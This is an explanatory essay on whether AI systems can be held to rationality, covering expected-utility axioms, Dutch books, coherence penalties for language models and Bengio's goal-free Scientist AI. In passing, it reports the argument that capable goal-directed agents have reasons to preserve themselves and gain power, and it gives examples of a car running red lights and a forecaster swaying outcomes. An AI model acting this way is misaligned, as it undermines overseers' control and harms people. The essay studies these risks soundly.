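# Whether AI can be constrained to act only rationally, and what bounded rationality implies for machine agents

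## The proposal and the ideas needed to judge it

Philosophers, economists and psychologists use rationality as a standard for judging whether someone's beliefs and choices make sense. People often fall short of it when they misjudge probabilities, prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, or choose differently because the wording of a question has changed. Artificial intelligence researchers have long described their aim as building rational agents, where an agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on it in pursuit of a goal. Decision theorists, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether such agents could meet the standard of rationality, and about what meeting it would involve for a machine with limited time and computing power.

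The proposal is that designers could require machines to act only rationally, much as engineers require a bridge to carry a certain load. Nobody can impose this requirement on people. Laws and schooling change what people do at the margin, but no one chose how human minds work and no one can rebuild them. The computer scientists David Parkes and Michael Wellman come close to this position. Their paper *Economic Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence* (2015) describes AI researchers as trying to construct a synthetic *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational agent of economic theory. An interviewer from Harvard SEAS, the university's engineering school, put Parkes's view more bluntly, writing that humans may not always make rational decisions, "but well-conceived algorithms do". The economist Wim Naudé's *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making* (2023) adds that economists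 troubled by people who violate their theory could try screening those people out, and that with AI the screening has in effect already happened, because the agents are not human.

Whether AI can be constrained to act only rationally depends heavily on what "rational" means. *(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023) surveyed how the field uses the word and found no unified definition of a rational agent.

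### What the requirement could mean

Suppose a bank uses software to make its loan decisions, and a regulator insists that the software act only rationally. The regulator might want coherence. If the software ranks Ana above Ben and Ben above Carla, it should not rank Carla above Ana, and if it gives an applicant a 90% chance of repaying, it should give her a 10% chance of not repaying. Or the regulator might want reasons. The software would then have to give a ground for every refusal, such as that the applicant's debts already take up half her income, and that ground would have to be what actually produced the refusal and hold up if her lawyer challenged it. Or the regulator might want the software to pursue the right goals and pursue them well, by finding people whom a loan would help and who can repay it, rather than people who will reliably miss payments and run up late fees.

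It is easy to have one of these without the others. A lender that maximises late fees can be coherent. It can even state its reason truthfully (this applicant will miss payments, and the bank profits when she does), though it would struggle to defend it. A loan officer with excellent aims may rank applicant A above B, B above C, and C above A without noticing. And a system might predict repayment very accurately from thousands of data points while offering nothing that a person would recognise as a reason.

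Philosophers describe the widest of these gaps as the one between *coherence* and *substantive rationality*. Coherence, also called structural rationality, is consistency among an agent's own beliefs, preferences and choices, whatever their content. Substantive rationality is responding correctly to reasons, including reasons for having one goal and not another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) gives the examples of gambling one's life savings on a horse race and believing in astrology. Someone could do either without contradicting herself, even though there are strong reasons against the bet and the evidence for astrology is poor.

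An inspector can catch a lending system's circular ranking of applicants without knowing anything about lending, because incoherence is a matter of form. To judge whether the system lends to the right people, she needs to know about the applicants, the evidence the system had, and the purpose of lending. Coherence is therefore much easier to require of a machine than good lending decisions, but it leaves out most of what a regulator probably cares about.

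Some philosophers, including T. M. Scanlon and John Broome, nevertheless use the word "rationality" only for coherence. In Broome's example, Lois has fish in front of her that, unknown to her, contains salmonella. She has a decisive reason not to eat it, but it would be odd to call her irrational if she did. The usual reply is that rationality involves only the reasons available from an agent's evidence. By that standard, a lending system that approves a loan based on an expertly forged payslip has not acted irrationally either, so even a fully rational system would sometimes lend to fraudsters.

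Beliefs can be incoherent together even when each is reasonable on its own. Evidence is rarely exact enough to permit a probability of 0.61 but rule out 0.60. So the evidence about an applicant might permit the lender to put her chance of repaying at 0.61, and also permit it to put her chance of defaulting at 0.40. Each figure is defensible, but together they add up to 1.01 instead of 1.

There is an opposite complaint, that coherence is too thin to deserve the name. *Normative and Descriptive Rationality (2018)* is a paper on how AI researchers borrowed the concept, and its argument is that anyone who treats consistency axioms as the whole of human rationality has redefined the word beyond recognition, since people ordinarily connect being rational with having and using reasons. (The paper goes on to relabel utility-maximising agents "ethical", which is harder to accept, given that an agent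 can maximise anything. The complaint doesn't depend on it.)

### Expected utility and its axioms

Expected utility theory is the orthodox account of coherent choice under uncertainty. The expected utility of an action is the value of its outcomes, each weighted by its probability and summed:

EU = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ)

Here u(o) is the value of outcome o to the agent, and p is the probability of o. The rational choice is the action with the highest total.

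Suppose a loan earns the bank $100 if the applicant repays and costs it $1,000 if she defaults, and the system estimates a 95% chance that she will repay. Assume the bank cares only about money and values every dollar equally, so that dollars can stand in for utility. Lending is worth 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45 and refusing is worth 0, so the system should lend. At a 90% chance of repayment, lending is worth 90 − 100 = −10, so the system should refuse.

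Most of what people care about isn't measured in dollars, so its utility has to be measured another way. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, derived utilities from preferences between gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. With Amsterdam's utility set at 0 and Cardiff's at 1, we can find Bangkok's by offering her a lottery between Amsterdam and Cardiff and raising the chance of Cardiff until she likes the lottery and Bangkok equally. If that happens when the chance is three quarters, Bangkok has a utility of ¾ × 1 + ¼ × 0 = 0.75.

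This assumes that she values a lottery by its expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that the assumption follows from four conditions on preferences that look much more modest. These conditions are the rationality axioms that later arguments rely on.

| Axiom | Condition | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | Of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent. | The lender can rank a loan to a baker against a loan to a student, or treat them as equally good. |
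| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. | A lender that prefers Ana to Ben and Ben to Carla does not prefer Carla to Ana. |
| Continuity | If B lies between a worse option A and a better option C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. | People cross a road to pick up $10, at a minute risk of death. |
| Independence | If A is at least as good as B, then a chance p of A, with C otherwise, is at least as good as the same chance of B, with C otherwise. | Someone who prefers tea to coffee also prefers a coin toss for tea or water to one for coffee or water. |

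Each condition has its critics. It is far from obvious that a rational agent must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty, and many philosophers think rationality permits such gaps in an agent's preferences. Most decision theorists ask only that the agent could fill the gaps without violating the other conditions.

The French economist Maurice Allais published a famous counterexample to Independence in 1953. People first choose between a certain $2,400 and a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many take the certain money. They then choose between a 34% chance of $2,400 and a 33% chance of $2,500, and many now prefer the chance of $2,500. The second pair is the first pair with a 66% chance of $2,400 removed from both options, so by Independence their ranking should have stayed the same. No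 assignment of utilities fits both choices, and many people who see this still don't want to change their answers.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if the agent ranks all lotteries by the expected value of a single function u, which assigns a number to each outcome. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit, like a temperature scale.

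The theorem puts no limit on what the outcomes are or how the agent ranks them. A lender whose u counts only late fees satisfies the axioms, and so does a lender whose u counts only loans to people named Ben. The theorem also doesn't require the agent to calculate anything, only to choose *as if* it maximised u. It applies only where the probabilities are known, as in a fair lottery, whereas a real lender has to estimate the chance of repayment. In 1954 Leonard Savage addressed such cases with a longer list of axioms, from which one can derive both a utility function and probabilities that represent the agent's beliefs. His theorem doesn't determine which goals are worth having either.

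### Money pumps and Dutch books

The best-known argument for obeying the axioms, whether the agent is a person or a machine, is that violating them can expose the agent to a *money pump*. This is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with what it started with but less money.

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) retells the original example from 1955. A dean offers a candidate a full professorship at $5,000. She prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000, because it pays so much more, and gives the dean $20 to switch. She prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant one, because it carries more prestige for only a little less money, and pays another $20. But she prefers the full professorship to the associate one for the same reason, and pays $20 again. She now has the contract she started with and is $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat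 the cycle.

Gustafsson himself points out that the argument is weak in this form. If the candidate knows the dean's whole plan, she can reason backwards from the last trade and see that accepting the associate post would lead her to buy back the full professorship. So she stops at the assistant post, having paid once for a post she preferred. If she doesn't know the plan, her loss may be due to ignorance rather than irrationality. Gustafsson then constructs money pumps that work even on agents with foresight, and argues that these support Completeness, Transitivity and Independence. For Continuity, he finds only something close to a money pump.

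The counterpart for beliefs is a *Dutch book*, a set of bets, each acceptable at the agent's stated probabilities, that together lose it money whatever happens. The lender that assigns 0.61 to repayment and 0.40 to default should be willing to pay 61 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the applicant repays, and 40 cents for a ticket worth $1 if she defaults. It would then have paid $1.01 for two tickets that together return exactly $1. *Dutch Book Arguments*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the proof that a bookmaker can construct such a set against any betting odds that violate the laws of probability. Conversely, given some restrictions on the bets, no such set exists against odds that obey those laws.

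An agent exposed to a sure loss need not suffer one. It can decline to bet, and it would be certain to gain if the bookmaker took the opposite side of each bet. Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who originated the argument, regarded incoherence as a kind of inconsistency in the agent's own opinions, which the bookmaker merely reveals. The practical worry is probably more serious for machines than for people. Few people with slightly incoherent beliefs ever meet a clever bookmaker, but a system that quotes terms to thousands of customers a day might well meet someone who has found the inconsistencies in its figures.

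The stronger versions of the probability laws require an agent to give every logical truth a probability of 1. An agent that cannot prove or refute a complicated statement might sensibly give it a probability of 0.5, but if the statement is a logical truth, this exposes the agent to a Dutch book. There is no general procedure for deciding which statements are logical truths.

### What designers control

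The proposal relies on a contrast between fallible people and machines that need not be fallible. Psychologists have catalogued many human *cognitive biases*, which are systematic departures of judgement or choice from a stated normative standard, such as the laws of probability. But some human shortcomings come from limits that machines share. *Bounded rationality* is decision-making by an agent with limited information, time and computing power. Herbert Simon set the agenda for its study in 1955. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* recounts that he called for a theory of rational behaviour compatible with the information and computational capacities that organisms actually have. Naudé observes that AI agents may compute far faster than people but also run on finite resources.

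A programmed system has designers in the sense that people write its rules. The lender's code might include a line that rejects any applicant whose debts exceed 40% of her income. An auditor can read that line, and a designer can delete it.

The designers of a learned system choose a type of model, data and a training signal instead of writing the decision rule themselves. The model is now usually a neural network, which is a long chain of arithmetic operations with many adjustable numbers called weights. The data might be 100,000 old loans with a record of which borrowers repaid. The training signal is typically a loss function, which measures how far the network's predictions are from the record. An algorithm then changes the weights a little at a time to reduce the loss. The result is a network that predicts repayment in whatever way the process happened to produce. If it counts certain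 postcodes against applicants, it does so because that reduced the loss on the old loans, not because a designer decided it should.

According to Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, people build their mistakes into the rules of a programmed system, while a learned system absorbs them from data that people produced. Language models are learned systems. They are neural networks that engineers train to predict text and then usually train further to follow instructions and act. When such a model gives answers that look irrational on a psychologist's test, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi argue, it need not be failing at its training goal, because the test measures something else. Training a network to predict the next word, for example, does not require it to have transitive preferences.

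So "the designers could require it" is a weaker claim about a learned system than about a programmed one. Designers can choose data and a training signal that favour rational behaviour and then test the result, but they cannot write the requirement into the code.

There are four main views of the proposal. Some defenders want machines to follow the axioms of decision theory, while others want them to act on reasons they can state and defend. Advocates of bounded optimality think perfect rationality is unattainable and would settle for the best program a given machine can run. Critics reply that rationality is the wrong thing to require. Much of the disagreement is about three questions: whether human biases are faults a machine could do without or shortcuts it would also need, whether training makes language models coherent, and whether anyone can specify rational behaviour for a learning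 system and check that the system behaves that way.

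## The view that machines can be held to the axioms of decision theory

Economists' model of the rational agent often describes people badly, but some defenders of the axioms think it would work much better as a specification for software. If people violate a theory of human behaviour, the theory is wrong, whereas a program that violates its specification has a fault that an engineer can fix.

Parkes and Wellman called a machine that would meet this specification *machina economicus*. They expected such machines to respect the idealised assumptions of economics better than people do. If so, economists' theories of how to design markets and other institutions might be more useful for machines than they have been for humans.

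In Harvard SEAS's *The unintended consequences of rationality*, Parkes points to internet advertising, where software agents already trade in markets built on such theories. The designers of these markets look for rules under which each participant does best by truthfully reporting what it wants. A simple example is the sealed auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose an advertiser values a slot at $10. Bidding $12 instead of $10 changes the result only if the best rival bid is between $10 and $12, and then she pays more for the slot than it is worth to her. Bidding $8 changes the result only if the best rival bid is between $8 and $10, and then she loses a slot she could have bought for less than it is worth to her. So she should bid $10. The rule produces honest bids only if bidders work this out or act as though they had, and a programmer can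 make sure that a bidding program does.

Some evidence also suggests that economic theory improves software. Naudé describes work by Jenkins and colleagues (2021) on recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or purchases. These systems usually learn to predict choices without representing trade-offs, such as whether two products are substitutes or complements. Jenkins and colleagues gave them utility functions of the kind economists use, and their predictions improved. This supports the proposal only modestly, because the systems were predicting what people would buy rather than making their own choices.

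Parkes doesn't expect machines to become fully rational. His best example of success is a program that effectively solved heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes. Reaching perfect rationality in that restricted game took decades of research. He says that "perfect rationality is not achievable in many complex real-world settings", and he thinks this will almost surely remain true. The axioms are therefore a target that designers can approach, and designers need a way to measure how far a machine falls short of it.

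### Turning theorems into penalties

In *Revealed Rationality*, the MIT economist Andrews (2026) works out how designers might hold language models to the axioms of decision theory. Andrews starts from *representation theorems*, such as Von Neumann and Morgenstern's, which state that some objective rationalises an agent's behaviour if and only if the behaviour satisfies certain axioms. An objective rationalises behaviour when an agent pursuing it could have behaved in exactly that way. The objective may be a set of probabilities, a utility function, or both.

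Most tests of rationality rely on the "only if" half of the theorem. An agent with a utility function has transitive preferences, so a model with circular preferences has no utility function. But a model with transitive preferences might still fail in some way that nobody thought to check. The "if" half rules this out once the model's answers satisfy all the theorem's axioms. An objective that fits the answers then exists, and no further test of the same answers could show them to be irrational by that standard.

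The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage concern preferences over every conceivable option, but nobody can ask a model infinitely many questions. Some of the axioms, such as Continuity, don't restrict a finite list of choices. Andrews therefore uses theorems that apply to a finite record of choices. They come from the study of *revealed preference*, the branch of economics that infers what agents want from what they choose.

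A tester generates artificial choice problems, collects the model's answers, and computes a penalty that is zero if some objective fits the answers. The tester doesn't need to know the right answers, because the penalty depends only on how consistent the model's answers are with one another. This makes it easy to test a model on many thousands of questions about budgets, whereas a person gets tired after a few dozen.

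Designers can report the penalty as a score, or they can add it to the loss function that training reduces:

total loss = usual loss + k × penalty

The designers choose k, and a larger k gives coherence more weight. The penalty should change smoothly so that training can reduce it a little at a time. Designers can use the penalty to train a neural network towards transitivity, which they cannot write directly into its weights. Andrews cites several experiments in which training made language models' probabilities more consistent, though none used his penalties.

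A model may answer the same problem differently when the tester rephrases it or reorders the words, so Andrews would include several phrasings of each problem and count any inconsistency as a violation. He would also give the model a fixed role for each batch of questions, such as a weather forecaster, and test for consistency only within that role, since it isn't clear that answers given in different roles should agree. This is a sensible way to run a test, but it weakens the requirement, because a model could pass as both a forecaster and an investor while giving the same storm a different probability in each role.

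### De Finetti's test for probabilities

Probabilities are incoherent exactly when they are open to a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Andrews uses this result, which goes back to de Finetti, to penalize incoherence by the size of the best Dutch book.

Suppose the model gives probabilities p₁, …, pₙ to n events. A bettor may buy or sell tickets at these prices, where a ticket on an event pays 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Let bᵢ be the number of tickets she buys on event i, with a negative number if she sells. In a possible state of the world ω, her profit is

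Π(ω) = b₁(t₁(ω) − p₁) + … + bₙ(tₙ(ω) − pₙ)

where tᵢ(ω) is 1 if event i happens in ω and 0 otherwise. She wants the bets whose worst result is as good as possible:

L(p) = max over b of min over ω of Π(ω), subject to |b₁| + … + |bₙ| ≤ 1

The constraint limits the bettor's total stake, since otherwise she could double her profit by doubling every bet. Maximising her guaranteed profit under this constraint is a *linear program*, which computers can solve efficiently. L(p) is the largest sure loss she can inflict on the model per unit staked, and it is zero exactly when the model's probabilities are coherent.

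Suppose a model gives both rain and no rain a probability of 0.6. A bettor sells the model half a ticket on each outcome, for 0.3 apiece.

| Bet | Her profit if it rains | Her profit if it doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sell half a ticket on rain | 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Sell half a ticket on no rain | 0.3 | 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 |
| Total | 0.1 | 0.1 |

She gains 0.1 whatever the weather. No other bets guarantee her more, so L(p) = 0.1. By a standard result about linear programs, L(p) is also the distance from p to the nearest coherent probabilities, measured as the largest change to any single probability. Here the nearest are 0.5 and 0.5, and each probability moves by 0.1.

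The linear program also catches mistakes that a short list of checks would miss. Suppose exactly one of three candidates will win an election, and the model gives each a probability of 0.4. Any two of these probabilities are consistent, since they add up to 0.8, but all three add up to 1.2 instead of 1. A bettor who sells a third of a ticket on each candidate collects 0.4 and pays out a third, for a sure gain of about 0.067.

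For a real test, Andrews suggests building events from combinations of simpler ones, such as rain in Boston without rain in New York. The tester then knows how the events are logically related and can write down the whole linear program without waiting for the weather. (The number of combinations can double with each simple event added, so the program may become very large.)

Coherent forecasts can still be very inaccurate. A model that gives rain in the Sahara a probability of 0.99 every day, and no rain 0.01, has a coherence penalty of zero. Testing its accuracy requires comparing its forecasts with the weather.

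### Afriat's test for choices

To test a model's preferences, Andrews uses a theorem that the economist Sydney Afriat published in 1967. The tester gives the model a budget and a list of prices, asks it to choose a bundle of goods, and repeats this with other prices and budgets.

If the model chooses bundle A when it could have afforded bundle B, it directly reveals a preference for A over B. If it also reveals a preference for B over C, then A counts as revealed preferred to C, even if the model never had to choose between them. The *Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference* requires that if A is revealed preferred to B, directly or through a chain of such preferences, then A did not cost strictly less than B when the model chose B. Otherwise, the model could have bought A and had money left over, so choosing B would suggest a strict preference for B.

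Afriat's theorem is that the choices satisfy this axiom if and only if they maximise some continuous, concave utility function that increases with the amount of each good. If the function did not have to increase, any choices at all would fit an agent that was indifferent between everything.

Suppose apples cost $1 and loaves $2, and the model spends $10 on 2 apples and 4 loaves. Prices then change so that apples cost $2 and loaves $1, and it spends $10 on 4 apples and 2 loaves. Both times, it buys more of whichever good is more expensive. At the first prices, the second bundle would have cost 4 × $1 + 2 × $2 = $8. At the second prices, the first bundle would have cost 2 × $2 + 4 × $1 = $8. The model could have bought the other bundle and kept $2 both times, so it has violated the axiom.

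Afriat also showed how to look for a utility function directly. The tester tries to find a utility uₜ for the bundle xₜ chosen in each round t, and a positive number λₜ, roughly the value of an extra dollar in that round, such that for every pair of rounds

uₛ − uₜ ≤ λₜ × (cost of xₛ at round t's prices − cost of xₜ at round t's prices)

In the example, each rejected bundle cost $2 less than the chosen one. The inequalities therefore require the apple-heavy bundle's utility to be at least 2λ₁ below the loaf-heavy bundle's, and the loaf-heavy bundle's to be at least 2λ₂ below the apple-heavy bundle's. Each bundle would need to have lower utility than the other, which is impossible.

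Andrews uses Afriat's *Critical Cost Efficiency Index* to measure the size of a violation. The index relaxes the test by counting A as revealed preferred to B only if B would have cost at most a fraction e of what the model spent on A. The index is the largest e at which the choices pass. In the example, each rejected bundle cost $8 out of a budget of $10, so the choices pass once e falls to 0.8. The index is therefore 0.8, and the penalty is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

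Andrews notes that the economist Federico Echenique has criticised common interpretations of the index, so this score may not mean that the model wasted a fifth of its money. The index can also miss violations. When a rejected bundle would have cost exactly as much as the chosen one, the index may be 1 even though the choices break the axiom. Andrews proves that drawing prices independently at random solves this problem, because exact ties then have probability zero. The proof assumes that the model spends its whole budget and that each choice depends only on that round's prices and budget. He also considers measuring how much money someone could extract from the model. That measure is positive exactly when the axiom fails, but it can jump when the choices change slightly, which makes it awkward for training.

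### Echenique and Saito's test for beliefs and choices together

A model can pass both of these tests and still fail to maximise expected utility. Its probabilities might be coherent and its choices might fit a utility function, yet no single set of beliefs would make sense of those choices as bets. A 2015 theorem by Echenique and Kota Saito covers this case.

The model now divides its budget between securities, each of which pays $1 in one state of the world and nothing otherwise. Suppose a rain security costs $2 and a dry security costs $1, and the model spends $8 on 3 rain securities and 2 dry ones. If it maximises expected utility and each extra dollar adds no more utility than the one before, it buys more rain securities than dry ones at these prices only if it assigns rain at least twice the probability of dry weather. The tester then offers both securities at $1 with a budget of $30,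 and the model buys 10 rain securities and 20 dry ones. Under the same assumptions, it makes this choice only if it assigns rain no more probability than dry weather.

The two purchases pass Afriat's test because the portfolio of 10 and 20 would have cost $40 at the earlier prices, when the model had only $8. The model has therefore revealed a preference in only one direction, and some utility function over portfolios fits its choices. But no single probability of rain can explain both purchases, whatever the model's utility function for money.

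Echenique and Saito's axiom rules out every inconsistency of this kind, including those spread over many rounds and states. The choices satisfy it if and only if one increasing, concave utility function for money and one probability distribution that gives every state some chance together explain them all. Because utility must be concave, the axiom excludes an agent that enjoys risk.

Andrews turns this into a penalty by ignoring comparisons between payoffs of similar size. In the example, the evidence that the model treats rain as likely depends on 3 being larger than 2. Suppose a payoff counts as larger only if it still exceeds the other after being multiplied by e. The evidence then disappears once e falls to 2/3, so the score is 2/3 and the penalty is 1/3.

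The test requires that some set of beliefs explain the model's bets, but those beliefs need not match the probabilities the model reports. A model could report a 0.3 probability of rain, bet consistently as though it were 0.7, and pass all three tests. This may matter in practice, because Yamin and colleagues (2026), cited by Andrews, found that the probabilities language models report do not fully account for their decisions.

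### Scientist AI

Andrews's penalties leave a machine with whatever goals it has and require only that its choices be coherent. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to constrain a machine's beliefs much more tightly and give it no goals at all. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed a system called Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. It would explain observations and answer questions with probabilities. They leave out goals because, in their view, nobody yet knows how to set an agent's goals to avoid unwanted behaviour. They also argue that almost any goal gives a capable agent reasons to preserve itself and gain power.

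The system's answers would approximate a *Bayesian posterior*. A Bayesian starts with a probability for each theory (the prior), raises or lowers it according to how well the theory predicted the data, and then averages the theories' predictions, weighted by their new probabilities. Suppose one theory gives a coin a 90% chance of landing heads, another gives it 50%, and both start out equally likely. After one head, the first theory has a probability of 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or about 0.64, and the chance of another head is about 0.76. Probabilities calculated exactly this way obey the laws of probability, so nobody could make a Dutch book against a system that bet according to them.

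By July 2026 the proposal had a mathematical framework. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes two features meant to keep the system free of goals. First, the training data distinguish between "someone claimed X" and "X is true". The system would learn from human writing by explaining why people wrote it, which should make it less likely to adopt their aims. Second, training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. If developers selected an election forecaster by how its published forecasts turned out, they might favour one whose forecasts influenced voters and so came true.

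Separate code that people can audit would take any actions. Before releasing an answer, this code would use the predictor to estimate how much the release would increase the log-odds of some specified harm, where the odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p). If the chance of harm is 0.1% when the answer is withheld and 1% when it is released, releasing it raises the odds about tenfold and the log-odds by about 2.3. With a threshold of 1, the code would withhold the answer.

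The paper's main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would raise the risk of the specified harm too far even with this safeguard in place:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors, before training, among those with about the same training loss. C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000. Nobody has measured either number for a real system. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that C is small because nothing in training rewards those errors. The theorem does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, or agents that people build on top of the predictor.

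The framework is still far from a working system. The paper sets out requirements for sorting claims from facts but gives no finished algorithm. Its accuracy guarantees hold in the limit of unlimited data and computation. In practice, according to the paper, the predictor "will never exactly represent a consistent probability distribution", so a real Scientist AI would fail de Finetti's test, though perhaps by very little. In September 2026 Canada and Germany committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars to LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio leads this work. In its announcement, LawZero (2026) described Scientist AI as still "being developed".

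Scientist AI, as a way of making machines act rationally, leaves the hardest choices to people, who have to define the harm and set the threshold. Bengio and colleagues say that identifying the right harm is very difficult, and they don't claim to have solved the problem.

### What passing the tests leaves open

Andrews acknowledges the same gap in his own proposal. A model that passes all three tests behaves as if it had a probability distribution and a utility function, but both could be terrible. In his interview with Harvard SEAS, Parkes says a self-driving car told to reach the city as quickly as possible might run red lights, weighing the chance of getting caught against the time saved. This behavior is coherent, so a penalty for incoherence would not discourage it.

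Andrews therefore wants designers to use the penalties alongside other kinds of training. He also suggests that coherence might help with the choice of goals, because if a model's choices fit some utility function, researchers can work out which functions fit and look for objectionable ones. They can't do this if the choices fit no utility function. I think this is the best argument for requiring coherence of a machine whose goals nobody yet trusts. However, a finite set of choices usually fits many utility functions, and some of them may imply different choices in the cases that matter most.

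The choice of axioms is also open to dispute. In a problem devised by Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather win $100 if a red ball is drawn than if a black one is. Many of the same people would rather win on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Red has a probability of 1/3, so the first preference implies that black has a probability below 1/3. The second implies the same about yellow. But black and yellow together have a probability of 2/3, so no assignment of probabilities fits both preferences.

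This pattern is called *ambiguity aversion*, a preference for known risks over unknown ones. It violates subjective expected utility, but Andrews notes that some people might want it in a system facing genuine uncertainty. In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for an agent that considers a range of probabilities and judges each option by the worst of them. Such an agent prefers red to black because the probability of black could be as low as 0. It also prefers "black or yellow", which has a known probability of 2/3, to "red or yellow", which could have a probability as low as 1/3.

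Economists have since developed ways to test finite sets of choices against such weaker standards. Penalising every departure from subjective expected utility would train ambiguity aversion out of a model, but a designer who used a test based on Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms could leave it in.

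## The view that machines can be held to reasons they can state and defend

A lending system could pass all of Andrews's tests and still be unable to explain to an applicant why it refused her loan. Some philosophers think rationality is mainly about acting for reasons one can give when asked. In their view, a rational machine would need a reason for whatever it does, and the reason would have to survive criticism.

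### From reasons to ethics

John Hooker and Tae Wan Kim, who teach business ethics at Carnegie Mellon University, defend the most ambitious version of this view. In *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (2019), they argue that a machine that really acted for reasons could not act unethically. They draw on Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century philosopher who tried to derive morality from reason alone.

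Hooker and Kim's argument begins with the claim that behaviour is an action only if it can be explained both by physical causes and by the agent's reasons. Chemistry and biology explain why a mosquito bites, and it would make no sense to add that the mosquito weighed its options. A hiccup is similar. But if someone holds her breath to stop her hiccups, we can explain her behaviour by her nerves and muscles, and also by the fact that she finds hiccups annoying and has heard that holding one's breath works. The agent's reasons don't have to be good, but they must be coherent enough to explain what she did. An autonomous agent, in this sense, acts for reasons of its own, so a machine that merely runs without human control is independent but not autonomous.

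Hooker and Kim next argue that the validity of a reason doesn't depend on who has it. If annoying hiccups justify one person in holding her breath, they justify it for anyone with annoying hiccups. Whoever acts for a reason therefore adopts a policy for everyone to whom the reason applies. Hooker and Kim conclude that an agent must be able to believe rationally that her reasons are consistent with everyone who has them acting as she does, which they call the *generalization principle*.

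Suppose someone lies just because deceiving people is convenient. If everyone did the same, nobody would believe the lies and she would deceive no one. Her policy would defeat its own purpose, which Hooker and Kim regard as a contradiction in her reasoning. They say contradictory reasons cannot explain behaviour, so her lie isn't an action at all. It follows that autonomous actions are never unethical. The argument doesn't rely on the agent being human, so it should apply to machines too.

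The principle permits some lies. Hooker and Kim give the example of office workers in Amsterdam who told the Nazi police that they didn't know where Anne Frank's family was. They lied to avoid giving the family away, and they would have achieved this even if everyone in their position had lied and the police had believed nobody.

### Testing a theft

An earlier paper, Hooker and Kim's *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* (2018), puts the test into logical notation. A shopper notices some watches in an open case, with no guard or camera nearby, and steals one. Her *action plan* is a rule that links her reasons to what she does:

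C₁ ∧ C₂ ⇒ A

Here C₁ is "I would like a new watch", C₂ is "I can get away with stealing one", and A is "I will steal the watch". For an agent a, the plan passes the test only if

◇P( C₁(a) ∧ C₂(a) ∧ A(a) ∧ ∀x( C₁(x) ∧ C₂(x) ⇒ A(x) ) )

P means "it is physically possible that", ◇ means "the agent can rationally believe that", and ∀x means "for everyone". So the shopper has to imagine a world where everyone who wants a watch and could get away with stealing one does so. Plenty of other customers want watches, so the shop would soon lock the case and install cameras. She could then no longer get away with stealing one, so C₂ would be false and her plan fails.

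Programmers already write many instructions in the form "if these conditions hold, do this", so they could test such a rule before a machine follows it. In the 2018 paper, the programmer is the agent and the test applies to the rules she gives the machine. The 2019 paper describes a machine that would write and test its own plans. It would need to know a good deal about people, including whether drivers would start ignoring ambulances that misused their sirens. Hooker and Kim call building such a machine an extremely daunting challenge.

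### Where the argument can fail

Whether a reason passes the test depends on how someone describes it. Hooker and Kim imagine a self-driving ambulance with a long list of narrow rules. Under one rule, the ambulance uses its siren, if that would be faster, when a patient needs a non-emergency ride from X to Y between 9 and 10 a.m. Such trips are so rare that other drivers wouldn't change their behaviour even if every ambulance followed the rule, so the rule passes. Every other rule on the list passes for the same reason. Together, though, the rules make the ambulance use its siren whenever that saves time, and if all ambulances did this, drivers would stop pulling over.

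Hooker and Kim reply that the test applies only to the most general rule that accurately describes the agent's reasoning. Here the rule is to use the siren whenever it saves time, and that rule fails the test. But finding the most general rule requires knowing what the agent would do in other cases. If a human ambulance driver uses his siren when he is late for a meeting with his boss, and would also use it when late to collect his children, his real reason is that he is in a hurry. Hooker and Kim leave it to people to identify these general rules.

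This is much harder when a neural network makes the choice. Hooker and Kim say that a network's output causes a robot's behaviour but is not a reason for it. A designer could write the rule "if the network recommends the siren, use it" and ask what would happen if every ambulance followed it. To answer, she would have to know what the network recommends in all sorts of traffic, which she can't determine by inspecting its weights.

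Consistency is also probably not enough for ethics. Suppose someone shops on Tuesday mornings because the supermarket is quiet then. If everyone who wanted a quiet supermarket did the same, it would be packed, so her plan defeats itself just as the thief's does. Yet she has done nothing wrong. Her plan could pass the consistency test if she described it as "shop whenever it is quiet", but then the verdict again depends on the description.

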